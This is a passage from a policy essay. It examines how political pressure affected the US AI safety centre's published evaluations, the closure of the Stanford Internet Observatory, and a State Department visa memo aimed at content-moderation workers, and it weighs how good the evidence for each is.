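In June, Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised reports with the White House that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. By November it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to help the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and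 money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The halt in publishing could be for security reasons, since a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack might help attackers. Safety staff at companies still lose an outside source of test results. The halt also differs from the complaints about "woke" AI, because the centre was studying the security risks that the administration had told it to study.

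### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Before Trump returned to office, the backlash had reached researchers outside government and industry. The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019 by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, studied abuse and false information on social media. During the 2020 election it worked with other groups to report misleading posts to platforms. Republicans in Congress and several plaintiffs accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, describes such accusations as part of a campaign that began in Trump's first term.

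Platformer reported in June 2024 that Stanford was winding down the Stanford Internet Observatory. Its director, Alex Stamos, had left the previous November. The university had not renewed the contract of the observatory's research manager, Renée DiResta, and other staff were looking for new jobs. Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal costs from lawsuits and congressional inquiries. Jim Jordan, whose committee had subpoenaed the university, celebrated the news as a victory for free speech.

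Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants were about to run out and that some work, including research on child safety, would continue. This explanation is plausible, because research centres often shrink when their first grants end. But outside pressure can also make grants harder to replace, because donors may avoid a centre that attracts subpoenas, and staff who spend months answering lawyers have less time to raise money.

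The legal costs make political pressure a likely contributing cause. Whether it was a necessary cause depends on whether Stanford could have found new funding if there had been no lawsuits or investigations. Stanford's applications to donors and the donors' replies would be better evidence of this than Jordan's celebration or Stanford's denial, because both sides had reputations to protect.

### The visa instruction

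In a December 2025 memo on H-1B visas, the State Department told consular officers to check applicants' CVs, LinkedIn profiles and press appearances for work on content moderation, fact-checking, misinformation or "compliance", a term that covers many employees who make sure a company obeys the law. The instruction applied even to applicants who had held a visa before. The memo followed a policy against foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans", which Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced in May. A spokesperson told NPR that Trump did not want other Americans to suffer as he had when platforms locked his accounts.

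Rubio later applied the policy to a former EU regulator and four independent researchers and advocates, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which helped bring a lawsuit challenging the policy. None of the five was on a company's safety staff at the time.

On 14 July 2026 a federal court in Washington temporarily blocked the policy in *CITR v Rubio* (2026). The court accepted that the government could legitimately act against foreign officials who use their powers to censor Americans. But according to a summary by Internet Cases, it thought the policy probably violated the First Amendment by also targeting private researchers and advocates for their work in favour of moderation. The Knight First Amendment Institute still listed the case as ongoing in November.

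No public figures show how many trust and safety workers lost a visa or a job offer because of the memo. Government data on H-1B applications would help little, because a trust and safety specialist may be listed as an analyst or software engineer. Trump had also introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B petitions in September 2025, which could explain a fall in foreign hiring that winter. The memo's effect would be visible only if trust and safety hiring fell more than hiring for similar jobs.

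Some effects of the backlash would not reduce hiring. For example, a company could employ the same person in Dublin instead of California, or an applicant could describe moderation work as "operations" on LinkedIn.

### Why this evidence is stronger than that for job cuts

The evidence that the backlash changed official work on AI is much stronger than the evidence that it caused job cuts at companies. Lutnick, NIST and the State Department all put political reasons in writing. No published company document shows an executive closing a responsible AI or frontier safety team to satisfy the government. However, NIST's compliance is a poor guide to how Google or Microsoft would respond, because a president can give orders to a government agency, but a company can ignore his opinions if it is willing to risk its government contracts.

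Like the evidence about job cuts, the evidence about products mostly consists of suggestive timing, and the companies had several motives. Unlike job cuts, though, products can be tested again by outsiders. Researchers can still download older versions of Llama and give them Anthropic's prompts. If the answers became more even-handed before January 2025, the executive orders can't explain that change. If they changed only afterwards, political pressure would be a more plausible cause, though better training methods could have produced the same result.
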